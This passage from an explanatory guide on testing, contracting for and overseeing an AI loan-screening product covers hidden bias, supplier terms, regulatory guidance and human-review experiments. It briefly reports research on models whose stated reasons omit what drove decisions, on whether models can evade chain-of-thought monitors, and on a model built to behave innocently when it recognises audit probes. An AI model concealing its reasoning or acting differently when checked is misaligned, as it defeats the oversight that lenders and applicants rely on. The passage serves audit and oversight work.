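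Karvonen and Marks studied a problem closer to the lender's in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025). They asked models to screen paired job applications that differed only in details indicating race or sex. Simple instructions not to discriminate had worked in earlier, artificial tests. But when the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups, in favour of Black and female candidates. The models' written reasoning showed no sign of this bias. The researchers found it by comparing the paired applications, and used their access to the models' internals to remove most of it.

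In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), Arcuschin and colleagues automated the search for hidden influences on a model's decisions, using hiring, university admissions and loan approval as test cases. Their method uses a language model to suggest details that might affect decisions, varies those details in the applications, and flags any that change the tested model's decisions without appearing in its stated reasons. It found influences such as the formality of an applicant's writing. The method needs only inputs and outputs, so a lender could use something similar on a product whose workings it can't inspect.

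Written reasoning is more reliable for some tasks than for others. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that models have trouble hiding what they are doing when a task is too hard to complete without writing out the steps. Written reasoning probably offers less protection in loan screening, because a postcode can influence a model's decision without the model writing anything down. The 2025 experiments also used models that developers have since replaced, so the lender can't assume that its own product gives false reasons at the same rates.

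A lender can test the reasons that an AI product gives for refusing applications. Regulatory Council's *Bank AI Audits*, a trade blog, suggests that auditors take a sample of refusals and compare the stated reasons with what caused each one. Suppose the lender takes 100 refused applications, corrects every problem that the product named and submits them again. If 62 now pass, the stated reasons mattered in those cases. The other 38 were refused even with those problems corrected, so their explanations left something out. Applicants who acted on such explanations could be refused again and would have good reason to complain.

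Other methods can support firmer explanations, but each has limits:

- A scorecard can list exactly how many points an applicant lost for each factor, because the points are the whole calculation.
- Tools such as LIME and SHAP alter an application in many small ways and estimate how much each detail contributed to the score. Slack and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020) that someone could build a discriminatory model that behaved innocently whenever it recognised these artificial applications. Few suppliers would go to that trouble, but different tools can also rank the same factors differently.
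- A counterfactual explanation names a change that would have reversed the decision. The lender can verify it, before putting it in a refusal letter, by resubmitting the application with that change. It doesn't show that this was the only change that would have worked.
- Researchers can sometimes trace a result through the model's internals. This needs access that the developer rarely gives, and skills that few lenders have.

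### What American bank regulators expect

American bank regulators have published guidance on testing bought models since 2011. They use "validation" to mean checking whether a model performs as expected, including how reliable it is and where its limits lie. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 text, known as SR 11-7, with a shorter one. The Federal Reserve calls the new text SR 26-2, and the OCC calls it Bulletin 2026-13. It doesn't apply to the British lender, but its section on suppliers covers the problem the lender faces.

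The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* accepts that a supplier may withhold code, data or methods that a bank would have if it had built the model itself, but it applies the same principles to supplied models. It advises the bank to validate the product or have an outside party do so, and to understand the product's design, underlying data and performance. The bank should then keep comparing the product's outputs with real results, and document and justify any changes it makes to suit its own business.

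The 2011 text was more specific about what to do:

| Subject | 2011 text | 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence from the supplier | Banks should require evidence of how the supplier developed the product, along with test results and known limitations | Banks should develop an understanding of the product, with no list of what to demand |
| When the supplier withholds code | Rely more on varying the inputs and on comparison with other models | The principles still apply, with no substitute tests in the section on suppliers |
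| If the supplier withdraws the product | Have a contingency plan | Not covered in the section on suppliers |

The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell describes the new expectations for suppliers' models as "streamlined". The general section on validation still includes comparison with other models as an option where examining a model's theory is impractical. But a bank negotiating with a reluctant supplier can no longer point to its regulator's view that suppliers should provide test results, as it could under the old text.

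The new text also allows banks to use a model before validating it if the need is urgent, as long as they pay more attention to its limitations and consider controls such as restricting its use. Until the 600 test cases are complete, the lender could restrict the product to recommending approvals and have staff decide every refusal.

The guidance is not enforceable. The agencies say they won't criticise a bank for departing from it, but they can still act if poor model management leads to a breach of the law or to unsafe practices. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

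The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", but still covers other kinds of AI. The regulators' validation principles in this text therefore apply to an American bank's traditional scorecard, but not to a product built on a language model. For such a product, a footnote leaves the bank to decide on suitable controls through its own risk management. An opinion piece in American Banker complains that this leaves bankers to sort out many of the concerns about AI, especially about agents, by themselves.

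When the agencies published the guidance, they promised to issue a request for information "in the near future" on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic AI. They do not appear to have issued it by early December 2026.

On 4 November, the OCC (2026) partly filled the gap on its own by publishing a framework to help its examiners assess banks' use of AI, which it now calls "super intelligence". The framework is aimed mainly at generative and agentic systems, and it ties the strength of a bank's controls, including independent validation, to the harm a failure could do, however sophisticated the technology is. A simple agent that can start payments may therefore need more checking than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. By the same reasoning, the lender's upgrade would need much more testing than its present product, even if the underlying model stayed the same.

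Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework sets no new expectations or enforceable standards for banks. The framework does suggest that banks watch for rare events that could cause serious harm, as well as average performance. A test of 300 cases that finds no failures can't rule out such events.

The agencies are also rewriting their guidance on suppliers of all kinds. Under their September proposal, banks would remain liable for what suppliers do when carrying out regulated banking activities, according to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). This guidance would also be non-binding, and the agencies have extended the comment deadline to 16 December, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party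 Risk Management Guidance* (2026).

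## Writing the contract

The lender's tests cover one version of the product at one point in time. To keep its knowledge current, the lender needs the supplier to report changes, keep records and allow more testing, which the supplier has little reason to do unless the contract requires it. The contract also sets how much of the lender's losses the supplier will share, which is very little under standard terms.

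### Terms that preserve oversight

The lender should ask for nine terms. Suppliers may object to any of them, sometimes with good reason, but there is usually a workable compromise:

| Term | Obstacle it addresses | Supplier's likely objection | Common compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents and logs | Secrecy about how the product works and what it did in a particular case | They would expose trade secrets | Test reports and decision logs in confidence, but no source code |
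| Notice of changes | Not knowing that a test is out of date | "We update every week" | Advance notice of major changes and a monthly list of the rest |
| Version pinning (staying on one model version until the lender agrees to change) | Changes that arrive before anyone has tested them | Old versions cost money to run and lack security fixes | A fixed period on the old version, except for urgent fixes |
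| Audit or independent assessment | Having to take the supplier's word | Every customer would want its own inspection | One shared assessment a year, plus a separate audit after a serious incident |
| Incident notice | Faults that appear first at other customers | A notice could look like an admission or identify another customer | The facts, without names or an admission |
| Help with regulators' questions | Having to explain a decision without the necessary information | It could take unlimited staff time | Some free hours, then an hourly rate |
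| Limits on data use | Losing control of applicants' data | The supplier needs data to improve its product | No training on applications, but some use of error statistics |
| Duties for subcontractors | Having no contract with the developer or cloud host | The developer won't change its standard terms | The supplier passes on what it can and lists what it couldn't get |
| Exit | Being stuck with a faulty product | The supplier needs predictable income | A right to leave early if the product fails an agreed test |

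A contract can require the supplier to give notice of changes, but it's easy to choose the wrong trigger. In the May 2025 version of its services agreement for businesses, since updated, OpenAI promised to tell customers about an update only if it materially reduced the service's functionality. An update could make a loan score harsher on irregular incomes without reducing its functionality, so a supplier with the same terms wouldn't have to tell the lender. A duty to report any change that makes the score less fair could also fail, because a supplier that never compares employed and self-employed applicants would have nothing to report. The lender should name events that the supplier can't overlook, such as a new model version, an edited system prompt, retraining or a new source of data.

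The lender also needs enough time to act on the notice. Retesting the product on 600 new cases would take 400 hours, or five weeks full-time for both underwriters, so thirty days' notice is too short. Sixty days would leave some time to discuss the results, and version pinning would keep the lender on the old version in the meantime.

The supplier may not be able to promise that. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as they stood in November 2026, allow Anthropic to end a customer's access for any reason on 30 days' notice, and to suspend it sooner in some circumstances, such as when continuing would materially raise Anthropic's costs. A supplier that builds on those terms can safely offer the lender 60 days only if it has negotiated something better or keeps a second model ready.

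OpenAI's 2025 agreement gave customers five business days after a notice of reduced functionality to decide whether to leave, but the lender would need five weeks to find out whether it should. The contract should therefore also start the period for leaving when the lender finishes its tests, and require the supplier to refund any months the lender has paid for but won't use. The supplier should also hand over the logs, because applicants in Britain usually have up to six years to take a complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service.

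Access to documents is much less useful if the lender can't show them to anyone. A broad confidentiality clause could stop the lender from volunteering the supplier's test results to a regulator or telling a refused applicant which factors counted, so the contract should expressly allow both.

Limits on the supplier's use of data can go too far. The lender doesn't want the supplier to train a competitor's product on its customers' bank statements. But the supplier can't correct the score properly without learning which borrowers defaulted. The contract could let the supplier use figures on defaults and errors to improve the lender's own score, while forbidding other uses of the applications.

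### The EU's model clauses

A lender can start from existing model clauses instead of drafting all this from scratch. A group of public buyers supported by the European Commission published its first set of model clauses for AI contracts in September 2023, before the EU had adopted the AI Act, and updated it in March 2025. The European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* offers a full version for high-risk AI, a light version for other AI, and a commentary.

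Credit scoring is high-risk, so the lender would start from the full version, the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025). These clauses fill a gap in the Act, which gives deployers no right to see the supplier's technical file. Under the clauses, the supplier hands over the file on delivery, and the file must be good enough for the buyer or an outsider to assess whether the system complies. The supplier also takes on these duties:

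- It tests the system before delivery against measures and thresholds set in advance, and does so in the buyer's own environment if the buyer asks.
- It builds the system to record events automatically, keeps the logs it controls and hands them over when the contract ends. Access to the logs in real time is an optional extra.
- It makes sure that the people overseeing the system can override it and bring it to a safe halt.
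- It uses the buyer's data only for the contract, unless the two have agreed otherwise in an annex, and destroys the data on request.
- It cooperates with an audit once a year or when it substantially modifies the system. The auditors can interview staff and visit the supplier's premises, and the buyer can publish their conclusions.

The buyer pays for any outside auditor. It also pays the supplier a reasonable fee for its trouble, unless the audit finds a breach. This seems a fair way to discourage needless audits and carelessness by suppliers.

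One optional clause goes further and obliges the supplier to help explain individual decisions by providing information that includes the source code and the data sets. Many suppliers would refuse to provide these, and the lender needs neither to give an applicant a counterfactual explanation.

The full version is weaker on changes and on companies further up the supply chain. The supplier must update its documents at least whenever it makes a substantial modification, but it doesn't have to warn the buyer beforehand or keep the old version running. The supplier must also describe any pre-trained model it obtained from another company, including the licence, but it doesn't have to pass its own duties on to that company. A lender using these clauses would need to add terms on both.

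A buyer would also need a main contract to attach the clauses to. The European Commission's *EU model contractual AI clauses*, which introduced an earlier version, explains that the clauses are not a complete contract and that buyers have to adapt them. The 2025 text sets no price, acceptance procedure, governing law or liability cap. Albert Sanchez-Graells, a professor of procurement law, calls the update "really minor" and complains in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement* that the commentary gives buyers little help in fitting the clauses into the rest of their documents. If, for example, the main contract takes precedence and contains a strict confidentiality clause, the supplier could use that clause to stop the buyer from publishing an audit.

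The light version is for systems that the Act doesn't class as high-risk, such as the lender's tool for summarising meetings. Buyers can tailor it to their needs. It covers subjects such as risk management and data governance, according to the OECD's *Model Contractual Clauses for the Public Procurement of Non-High-Risk AI* (2026). Neither version is an official position of the Commission. The European Commission (2025) warns that the light version is an unfinished working document and that buyers use it at their own risk.

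Private companies can also use the clauses. Cooley's *Model contractual clauses for AI procurement in the EU* recommends them as a practical tool for any private organisation that buys or sells AI, but suppliers do not have to accept them.

### The US government's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for American federal agencies, has written a contract clause for large language models. It took effect on 19 October 2026 as a "class deviation", a policy that GSA can apply before it makes a formal rule. The clause will stay in force until GSA withdraws it or completes that rule (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). GSA planned to add it to its main catalogue of contracts on 6 November, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

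The two sets of terms have different strengths:

| Subject | EU full version | GSA clause |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Optional template | Mandatory where it applies, with a formal rule to follow |
| Changes | Updated documents after a substantial modification | Notice within seven days of a material change that worsens bias, safeguards, performance or truthfulness |
| Breaches | Immediate correction, and the supplier informs the buyer | Notice within 72 hours of a material violation |
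| Checking | Yearly audit, with access to staff and premises | Automated assessments by the government |
| Stopping | The system must have a stop function | The government can suspend use at any time |
| Subcontractors | No general duty to pass terms on | Duties for subcontractors that handle government data |

The seven-day notice is faster than anything in the EU text, but it depends on the supplier noticing that a change made its product worse. GSA can run its own tests, which partly makes up for this. The clause also overrides any conflicting terms that a federal employee accepts by clicking a button. The lender could easily copy that rule, which would protect it if an employee agreed to new terms while installing an update.

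If the lender copied the rule on subcontractors into its contract, the rule would cover the developer, whose model processes each application, but not the data company, which never handles the lender's data. Yet the data company may be the only one that knows how few self-employed borrowers its records include.

GSA's March draft of this clause would have required contractors to use only American AI and to let the government use their systems for any lawful purpose. The June draft dropped both demands and protected source code, model weights and trade secrets from disclosure, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, still objected that the developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, couldn't workably take on the duties assigned to them. Nvidia argued that duties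 should fall on whoever handles the data, and the final clause largely takes that approach.

Large buyers can also use such clauses for purposes that have little to do with oversight. The final text lets the government assess models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said in *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) that different people could interpret this phrase very differently. Suppliers can't easily test their products against such a phrase, as they could against a numerical error limit.

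### Why the lender would get less

A public body can write its terms into a tender, leaving suppliers to accept them or not bid. But even GSA, which buys for a whole government, had to compromise with companies such as Microsoft and Nvidia. The lender, which pays £240,000 a year, will probably start from the supplier's standard contract. The supplier may in turn have accepted the developer's standard terms online, without speaking to anyone.

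The lender could still agree common terms with other lenders, so that the supplier negotiates once instead of 30 times. It could also offer a two-year commitment in return for logs and 60 days' notice. If it is a bank, it can cite the Prudential Regulation Authority, which expects banks to secure audit and information rights in their important outsourcing contracts. A supplier that wants to sell to banks has to take that seriously. If the supplier refuses everything, the lender can limit what it uses the product for, perhaps to recommending approvals only.

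### How much of the loss comes back

Suppose that the product makes 100 serious errors a month, or 1,200 a year, which is the highest rate that the lender's clean test of 300 cases couldn't rule out. The lender might spend only £50 on a wrong refusal that it corrects at once, but errors that go unnoticed for months cost more. If each of the 1,200 errors costs £1,000 in compensation and staff time and £500 in lost profit, the total is £1.8 million a year.

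A liability cap limits how much one party can recover from the other. If the contract caps the supplier's liability at one year's fees, the lender can recover at most £240,000, or 13% of its loss, and bears the other £1.56 million itself.

The lender may not recover even the capped amount, because it must first show that the supplier broke a promise and that the contract allows claims for the kind of loss it suffered. For example, a smaller failure of 100 errors would cost the lender £150,000, which is well under the cap. If the contract excludes lost profit, the claim falls to £100,000. If the supplier sold the product "as is", meaning with whatever faults it has, a wrong refusal may not break any promise, and the lender may recover nothing.

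The lender therefore needs a warranty, an enforceable promise about the product. Many software contracts contain a warranty that the product will match its documentation. Such a warranty is useful only if the documentation includes something measurable, so the lender should attach the supplier's test report to the contract.

Alternatively, the two companies could agree an error limit, but they would have to allow for chance. Suppose the supplier warrants that the product makes serious errors in no more than 1% of self-employed applicants' cases, and the lender tests 300 of them. A product with an error rate of exactly 1% would make four or more errors in about one test in three, so the supplier could fairly object to paying if the lender found only four. If the contract instead required eight or more errors for a breach, a product at the limit would fail only about 1% of the time. The 13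 errors the lender found in its earlier test would still be a breach.

The remedy for a broken promise matters as much as the promise itself. Suppliers often offer service credits, which are discounts on future bills. A credit of 10% of the monthly fee would be worth £2,000 to the lender, against £150,000 of losses that month. A right to have the score retrained would be worth much more. The retraining considered earlier would cost the supplier £20,000 once and prevent four fifths of the errors, saving the lender £1.44 million a year if losses would otherwise continue at that rate.

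The lender could ask for a higher cap, which contracts sometimes set for particular risks, such as a data breach. But a cap that covered the whole £1.8 million would equal seven and a half years' fees, and the supplier would reasonably want payment for taking on that risk. If it put the chance of such a loss at one in twenty each year, it would need another £90,000 a year to break even.

The lender may do better to negotiate for early notice of model updates. If an update caused the errors, and notice of it led the lender to retest and stop using the product after two months, the lender would suffer 200 errors costing £300,000. That would save it £1.5 million, more than six times the most it could recover under the cap. It would save this only if the retest found the fault, but giving notice costs the supplier very little.

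### What two developers offer

A supplier that uses Anthropic's services may have little legal protection to pass on to its own customers. Anthropic provides its services and their outputs "as is" and doesn't promise that outputs are accurate. Customers have to judge whether an output suits their purpose and whether a person should review it. The terms exclude liability for lost profits, lost business and indirect losses, and cap most other claims at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. OpenAI's 2025 agreement had the same 12-month cap, with exceptions for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. Its warranties were slightly more generous because OpenAI promised that its services would materially match their documentation.

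These caps apply to the lender's supplier, which spends about £24,000 a year on model access for the lender's product. Its cap would also include what it pays to serve its other customers, but many of them would probably claim at once if the model had a fault.

An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses from specified claims, and both developers offer one for intellectual property. If someone sues a customer claiming that an output infringes copyright, the developer may defend the customer and pay. Anthropic doesn't apply its cap to this promise, but it excludes claims that arise from combining its services with other companies' technology, as the loan-screening supplier does. Neither developer's indemnity covers a claim that the product discriminated against a borrower, though the lender is much more likely to face that claim than a copyright one.

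OpenAI's agreement also required a business that built an application on its models to indemnify OpenAI for losses from third-party claims related to that application, and the cap didn't apply. If a refused applicant had sued OpenAI over the loan-screening product, the supplier could have faced unlimited liability to OpenAI, even though its own claims against OpenAI were mostly capped.

English courts can refuse to enforce an unreasonable cap on liability in a company's standard terms, but they are reluctant to do so for a business that could have negotiated. A supplier using Anthropic's standard terms might not be able to challenge a cap in an English court, because for British customers those terms are governed by Irish law and send most disputes to arbitration in Dublin.

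### The survey behind the 88%

Articles about AI contracts often repeat that 88% of AI suppliers cap their liability and only 17% offer some kind of warranty. The figures go back to Mack, in *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, an article for Stanford's legal technology centre. Olga Mack used data from TermScout, a company that reviews and certifies contracts, to compare AI suppliers with sellers of other online software:

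| Term | AI contracts | Comparison figure |
|---|---|---|
| Caps the supplier's liability | 88% | 81% |
| Caps the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |
| Warrants that the product matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |
| Commits the supplier to comply with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |
| Lets the supplier use customers' data beyond what the service needs | 92% | 63% |

Later accounts disagree about what the survey measured, probably because there are two separate figures of 17%. One concerns documentation, and the list of questions in TermScout's *Contract Clause Database* includes whether the supplier warrants that its services will comply with documentation or specifications. The other concerns compliance with the law. Neither measures whether suppliers promise that their AI is accurate.

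Mack's article gives no amount for the liability caps and says only that they are often fixed sums below industry norms. Sneider (2026), in *AI Vendor Contract Negotiation*, nevertheless states that 88% of AI suppliers cap their liability at a single month's subscription fees. The two developers' terms described above allow 12 months' fees. On the lender's contract, a one-month cap would be £20,000 and a 12-month cap would be £240,000.

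Mack doesn't give the number of AI contracts either, describing them only as a sampling. With 50 contracts, the margin of error on the 88% would be about nine percentage points, so the difference from ordinary software could be chance. The gap on documentation warranties is wider and so less likely to be chance. It also isn't clear how many contracts were suppliers' opening offers. Legal Evolution's *What is market for limitation of vendor liability* (2022) describes an earlier TermScout data set that separated 880 standard supplier forms from 289 negotiated agreements, and treats the negotiated ones as the better guide to what the market accepts. Without that separation, the lender can use the 88% to judge what a supplier is likely to propose, but not what it might concede.

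### Agents and terms written for software

Most of these terms assume that a person decides what to do with the software's output. Anthropic, for example, requires its customers to evaluate outputs before using or sharing them. A loan officer can evaluate a score before using it, but can't evaluate a refusal letter before it goes out if an AI agent has already sent it.

A documentation warranty also fits agents badly. A manual can specify what happens when someone presses a button, but it can't list every sequence of steps an agent might choose. Unless the agent stopped working altogether, the supplier could argue that it was behaving as documented. A cap tied to annual fees doesn't reflect how quickly an agent can make errors. At £1,500 an error, the lender's cap would cover 160 errors, a third of the 480 applications the agent would handle in a day.

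Suppliers have started to write terms for agents, mainly to make clear that the customer is responsible. The section of OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026, updated on 13 November) on Dots agents and related features makes customers responsible for what the agents do on their behalf, and for oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", which includes reviewing the agents' actions and communications. Holding the customer responsible is reasonable if it gives an agent careless instructions or access to the wrong bank account. It is harder to justify if the fault lies in the model, where the customer can't see it. The review requirement also makes an agent less worth buying, since a lender that reviewed every letter would save much less time.

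A better contract would divide responsibility according to what the agent is allowed to do. The lender and supplier would list the actions the agent can take alone, those that need approval and those it must never take. They might allow it to request bank statements freely but send no more than 20 refusal letters an hour until someone has checked a sample. The supplier would log every step, guarantee that the lender could stop the agent within a few minutes, and pay for any action outside the agreed limits. The supplier can reasonably accept that risk because ordinary software can enforce most of the limits, whatever the model outputs. The lender would still bear most of the risk of bad decisions within those limits.

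### Insurance and people outside the contract

Some insurers have begun to exclude AI, so the lender's insurance may not cover what the supplier won't. State of AI's *AI in Client-Facing Contracts* describes a Hamilton Insurance Group exclusion that removes professional liability cover for any claim "in any way involving" generative AI, and a W.R. Berkley exclusion that removes AI-related claims from several kinds of policy, including cover for directors and for professional mistakes. Wording as broad as Hamilton's could defeat a claim even if the AI had only drafted the letter and a person had made the mistake. These examples don't show how common such exclusions are, so the lender has to read its own policies.

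The lender should also ask about the supplier's insurance. If 30 lenders each claimed £240,000 after one faulty update, the supplier would owe £7.2 million. A small software company without insurance might be unable to pay, however generous its contracts were. The lender can require the supplier to hold a set amount of cover, show that the policy doesn't exclude AI, and report any change at renewal.

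These terms only move money between the companies that signed them and their insurers. The applicant didn't agree to the cap, so it doesn't limit what she can claim from the lender. The lender also can't use the contract to hand its regulatory duties to the supplier, and FCA rules forbid firms from insuring themselves against the regulator's fines. If the supplier goes bankrupt before paying its £240,000, the lender still owes its applicants whatever compensation the law gives them.

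## Arranging human review that can change the outcome

A contract can compensate the lender for a wrong refusal, but the applicant is still refused. To prevent this, someone at the lender has to notice the mistake before the refusal is sent and be able to correct it. Their chances of doing so depend on which decisions they see, what the product shows them and how many files they have already read that day.

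### Four ways to arrange review

| Arrangement | What the lender's staff do | What it does well | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every decision | Open all 10,000 files before any letter goes out | Can correct any decision before it does harm | Errors that tired reviewers wave through |
| Approval of selected decisions | Open borderline cases and refusals of self-employed people | Spends time where errors are common | Errors of a kind nobody expected |
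| Supervision with power to stop | Watch the refusal rate and stop the product if it jumps | Limits sudden faults that affect many people | Single mistakes, and unfairness present from the start |
| Later sampling | Recheck 300 random decisions each month | Measures the error rate and turns up surprises | The applicants have already had their letters |

Gaube and colleagues distinguish three aims of human oversight, each harder than the last: taking over when the AI fails, detecting its errors, and making people and AI together perform better than either would alone. A lender that only wants someone to stop the product in a crisis needs much less from its staff than one that expects them to improve on every score the product gives.

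Supervision works only if the warning comes early enough for someone to act on it. The Uber test car in the 2018 crash alerted its operator only 0.2 seconds before impact, after driving itself for almost 20 minutes, according to The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*. The lender can give itself more time by holding every refusal letter until the next morning. If refusals jump on Tuesday afternoon, the operations manager can stop the product before any of that day's letters go out.

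Most organisations will want to combine several forms of human review. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) advises them to match the review to the stakes, with a person approving each decision that exceeds a set value or affects vulnerable people. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, concluded from a case study of credit lending that human judgement matters most in ambiguous cases. A lender might therefore have staff decide borderline applications and those from people who have told it they are seriously ill, and review a random sample of the rest. Under the ICO's draft guidance, refusals that nobody reviewed beforehand would count as solely automated, so those applicants would need a way to have a person reconsider the decision.

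### What Article 14 asks for and what the supplier decides

*Article 14* of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's online edition, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The provider can build them into the product or specify them for the deployer to carry out. In both cases the provider decides on the measures before the product goes on sale, so the lender's reviewers depend on choices the provider made without them.

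The article also lists what the design must enable a reviewer to do. It leaves the details open, but for the loan-screening product they might look like this:

| The reviewer must be able to | A design that helps | A design that gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and notice anomalies | A warning on files with irregular deposits, which the product misreads | A bare score |
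| Stay aware of automation bias | The score stays hidden until the reviewer has recorded a view | "REFUSE" in red at the top of the file |
| Interpret the output correctly | Three factors that the supplier has tested | A fluent paragraph of untested reasons |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | One button, and a box for the reason | A manager's signature for every override |
| Stop the system safely | A stop button that also holds unsent letters | A stop button that leaves queued letters to go out |

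The lender can work around some bad designs. If the product always shows the score first, reviewers can read the application in the lender's own loan system before opening the product. But the lender can't add a missing stop button or obtain reasons that the product never records, so a loan officer should try the review screen with real files before the lender signs the contract.

Article 14 sets no minimum for how many errors reviewers must catch. A supplier could provide everything in the middle column and the lender's staff might still miss most wrong refusals. The article does not require a second reviewer for credit scoring, but it does for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can exempt policing, migration, border control and asylum.

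A supplier can also change how human review works after the sale. Claude Code is a programming agent that used to ask for approval before running most commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that from 14 August, new sessions on several plans started in a mode where an automated check decides whether a command runs. Customers who had already set their own default kept it. But if a small firm had never changed the setting and had told its auditors that "a developer approves every command", that statement could have become false.

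### What experiments show about reviewers

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested human review with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each professional chose between two applicants for a job or loan, 12 times. The applicants were real people who had earlier completed timed arithmetic tasks and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

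A third of the professionals decided alone. Another third received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest received them from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind they had and showed how each characteristic affected the grade.

The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one. Without AI, they slightly favoured women. With the fair AI, that preference disappeared, and with the discriminatory AI, it turned into a preference for men. The fair AI did not remove bias based on nationality.

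Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by following the AI completely. The researchers call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. A high override rate is therefore poor evidence of good review, because these professionals often overrode the AI and its discrimination still affected their choices.

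The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers better guidance on when to override the AI, along with data on their own performance. In interviews after the experiment, 13 participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for such guidance. The experiment did not test whether either measure works.

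American participants followed recommendations much more closely in an experiment led by the University of Washington. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) gave 528 people up to four minutes to pick three of five CVs for an interview. Two White candidates and two from another racial group were about equally qualified, and the fifth candidate was clearly unsuitable. Across 1,526 usable trials, people chose the two racial groups at similar rates when they had no AI or an unbiased one. When the AI recommended only one group for a high-status job, about 90% of choices favoured that group. When the AI was moderately biased, people's choices closely matched its recommendations, with no significant difference between them.

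Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor shifted towards them in some conditions, so Article 14's requirement that reviewers be aware of automation bias may not achieve much by itself. Taking an unconscious bias test beforehand appeared to raise the selection of candidates who went against racial stereotypes by about 13%, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

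The candidates' similarity probably explains some of this. Participants lost nothing by letting the AI break a near-tie. A loan officer who can see from the bank statements that an applicant can afford the loan has firmer grounds to disagree with a low score. But borderline applications are also close to ties, and those are the ones a lender is most likely to send to a human reviewer. For these cases, the lender should hide the score until the reviewer has decided.

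Older research also found that adding a person often makes decisions worse. In 2024 Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Working together tended to improve results when people were better than the AI at the task, and to worsen them when the AI was better. AI has improved a great deal since, so people are probably better at fewer tasks now. A reviewer can still help by using information the model doesn't have, such as the reason a plumber had no income in February.

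### When review creates more errors than it fixes

Suppose the lender has staff spend six minutes on each of its 10,000 monthly applications. That takes 1,000 hours a month, the full-time work of about six people. Suppose 100 of the product's outputs are wrong, all of them refusals, and 84 of those concern self-employed people, as in the earlier example. Assume that reviewers catch 60% of the wrong outputs and mistakenly overturn 2% of the correct ones.

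The reviewers fix 60 of the 100 errors, but they also overturn 2% of the 9,900 correct outputs, which creates 198 new errors. The lender has paid for 1,000 hours of work and now has 238 errors.

| What staff review | Files | Hours | Errors fixed | Errors created | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Every application | 10,000 | 1,000 | 60 | 198 | 238 |
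| Every refusal | 4,640 | 464 | 60 | 91 | 131 |
| Self-employed people whom the score rejects | 400 | 40 | 50 | 6 | 56 |

Reviewing every file works badly because 99% of the files are correct, so even careful reviewers have far more chances to introduce an error than to correct one. Even if they caught all 100 errors, they would still create 198 new ones. Reviewing only the 400 rejections works because about a fifth of them are wrong.

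Several other changes would reverse the result for full review:

- Reviewers overturn fewer correct outputs. They break even at about 0.6%, because 0.6% of 9,900 is roughly 60.
- The product is worse. With the same reviewers, full review starts to help once more than about 3.2% of outputs are wrong.
- The errors they fix matter more. Full review would still pay if each was more than 3.3 times as harmful as each error created.
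- A second person checks each overturned decision. If that person confirms 90% of the good corrections and a quarter of the bad ones, the lender fixes 54 errors and creates about 50. This adds only 258 files, or 26 hours.

The assumed rates are plausible. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, people who had to approve every action by a simulated AI assistant blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond their instructions and 5.9% of the actions the task required. At the 5.9% rate, the lender's reviewers would create 584 errors a month. But the participants were ordinary consumers supervising errands, and experienced underwriters may be better or worse at judging loans.

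The lender can test its reviewers by adding old applications with known answers to their queue without marking them. If the reviewers overturn none of 500 correct outputs, then by the rule of three their highest plausible rate of mistaken overturns is about 0.6%, which is the break-even point. Reviewing those 500 takes 50 hours. Adding refusals known to be wrong would also show how many errors the reviewers catch.

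### Whether oversight rules excuse bad systems

Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, went further than saying that review often fails. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), he argued that rules requiring it can make matters worse. He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Some restricted decisions based solely on automation, some stressed that staff must keep their discretion, and some demanded "meaningful" human input. The argument runs as follows:

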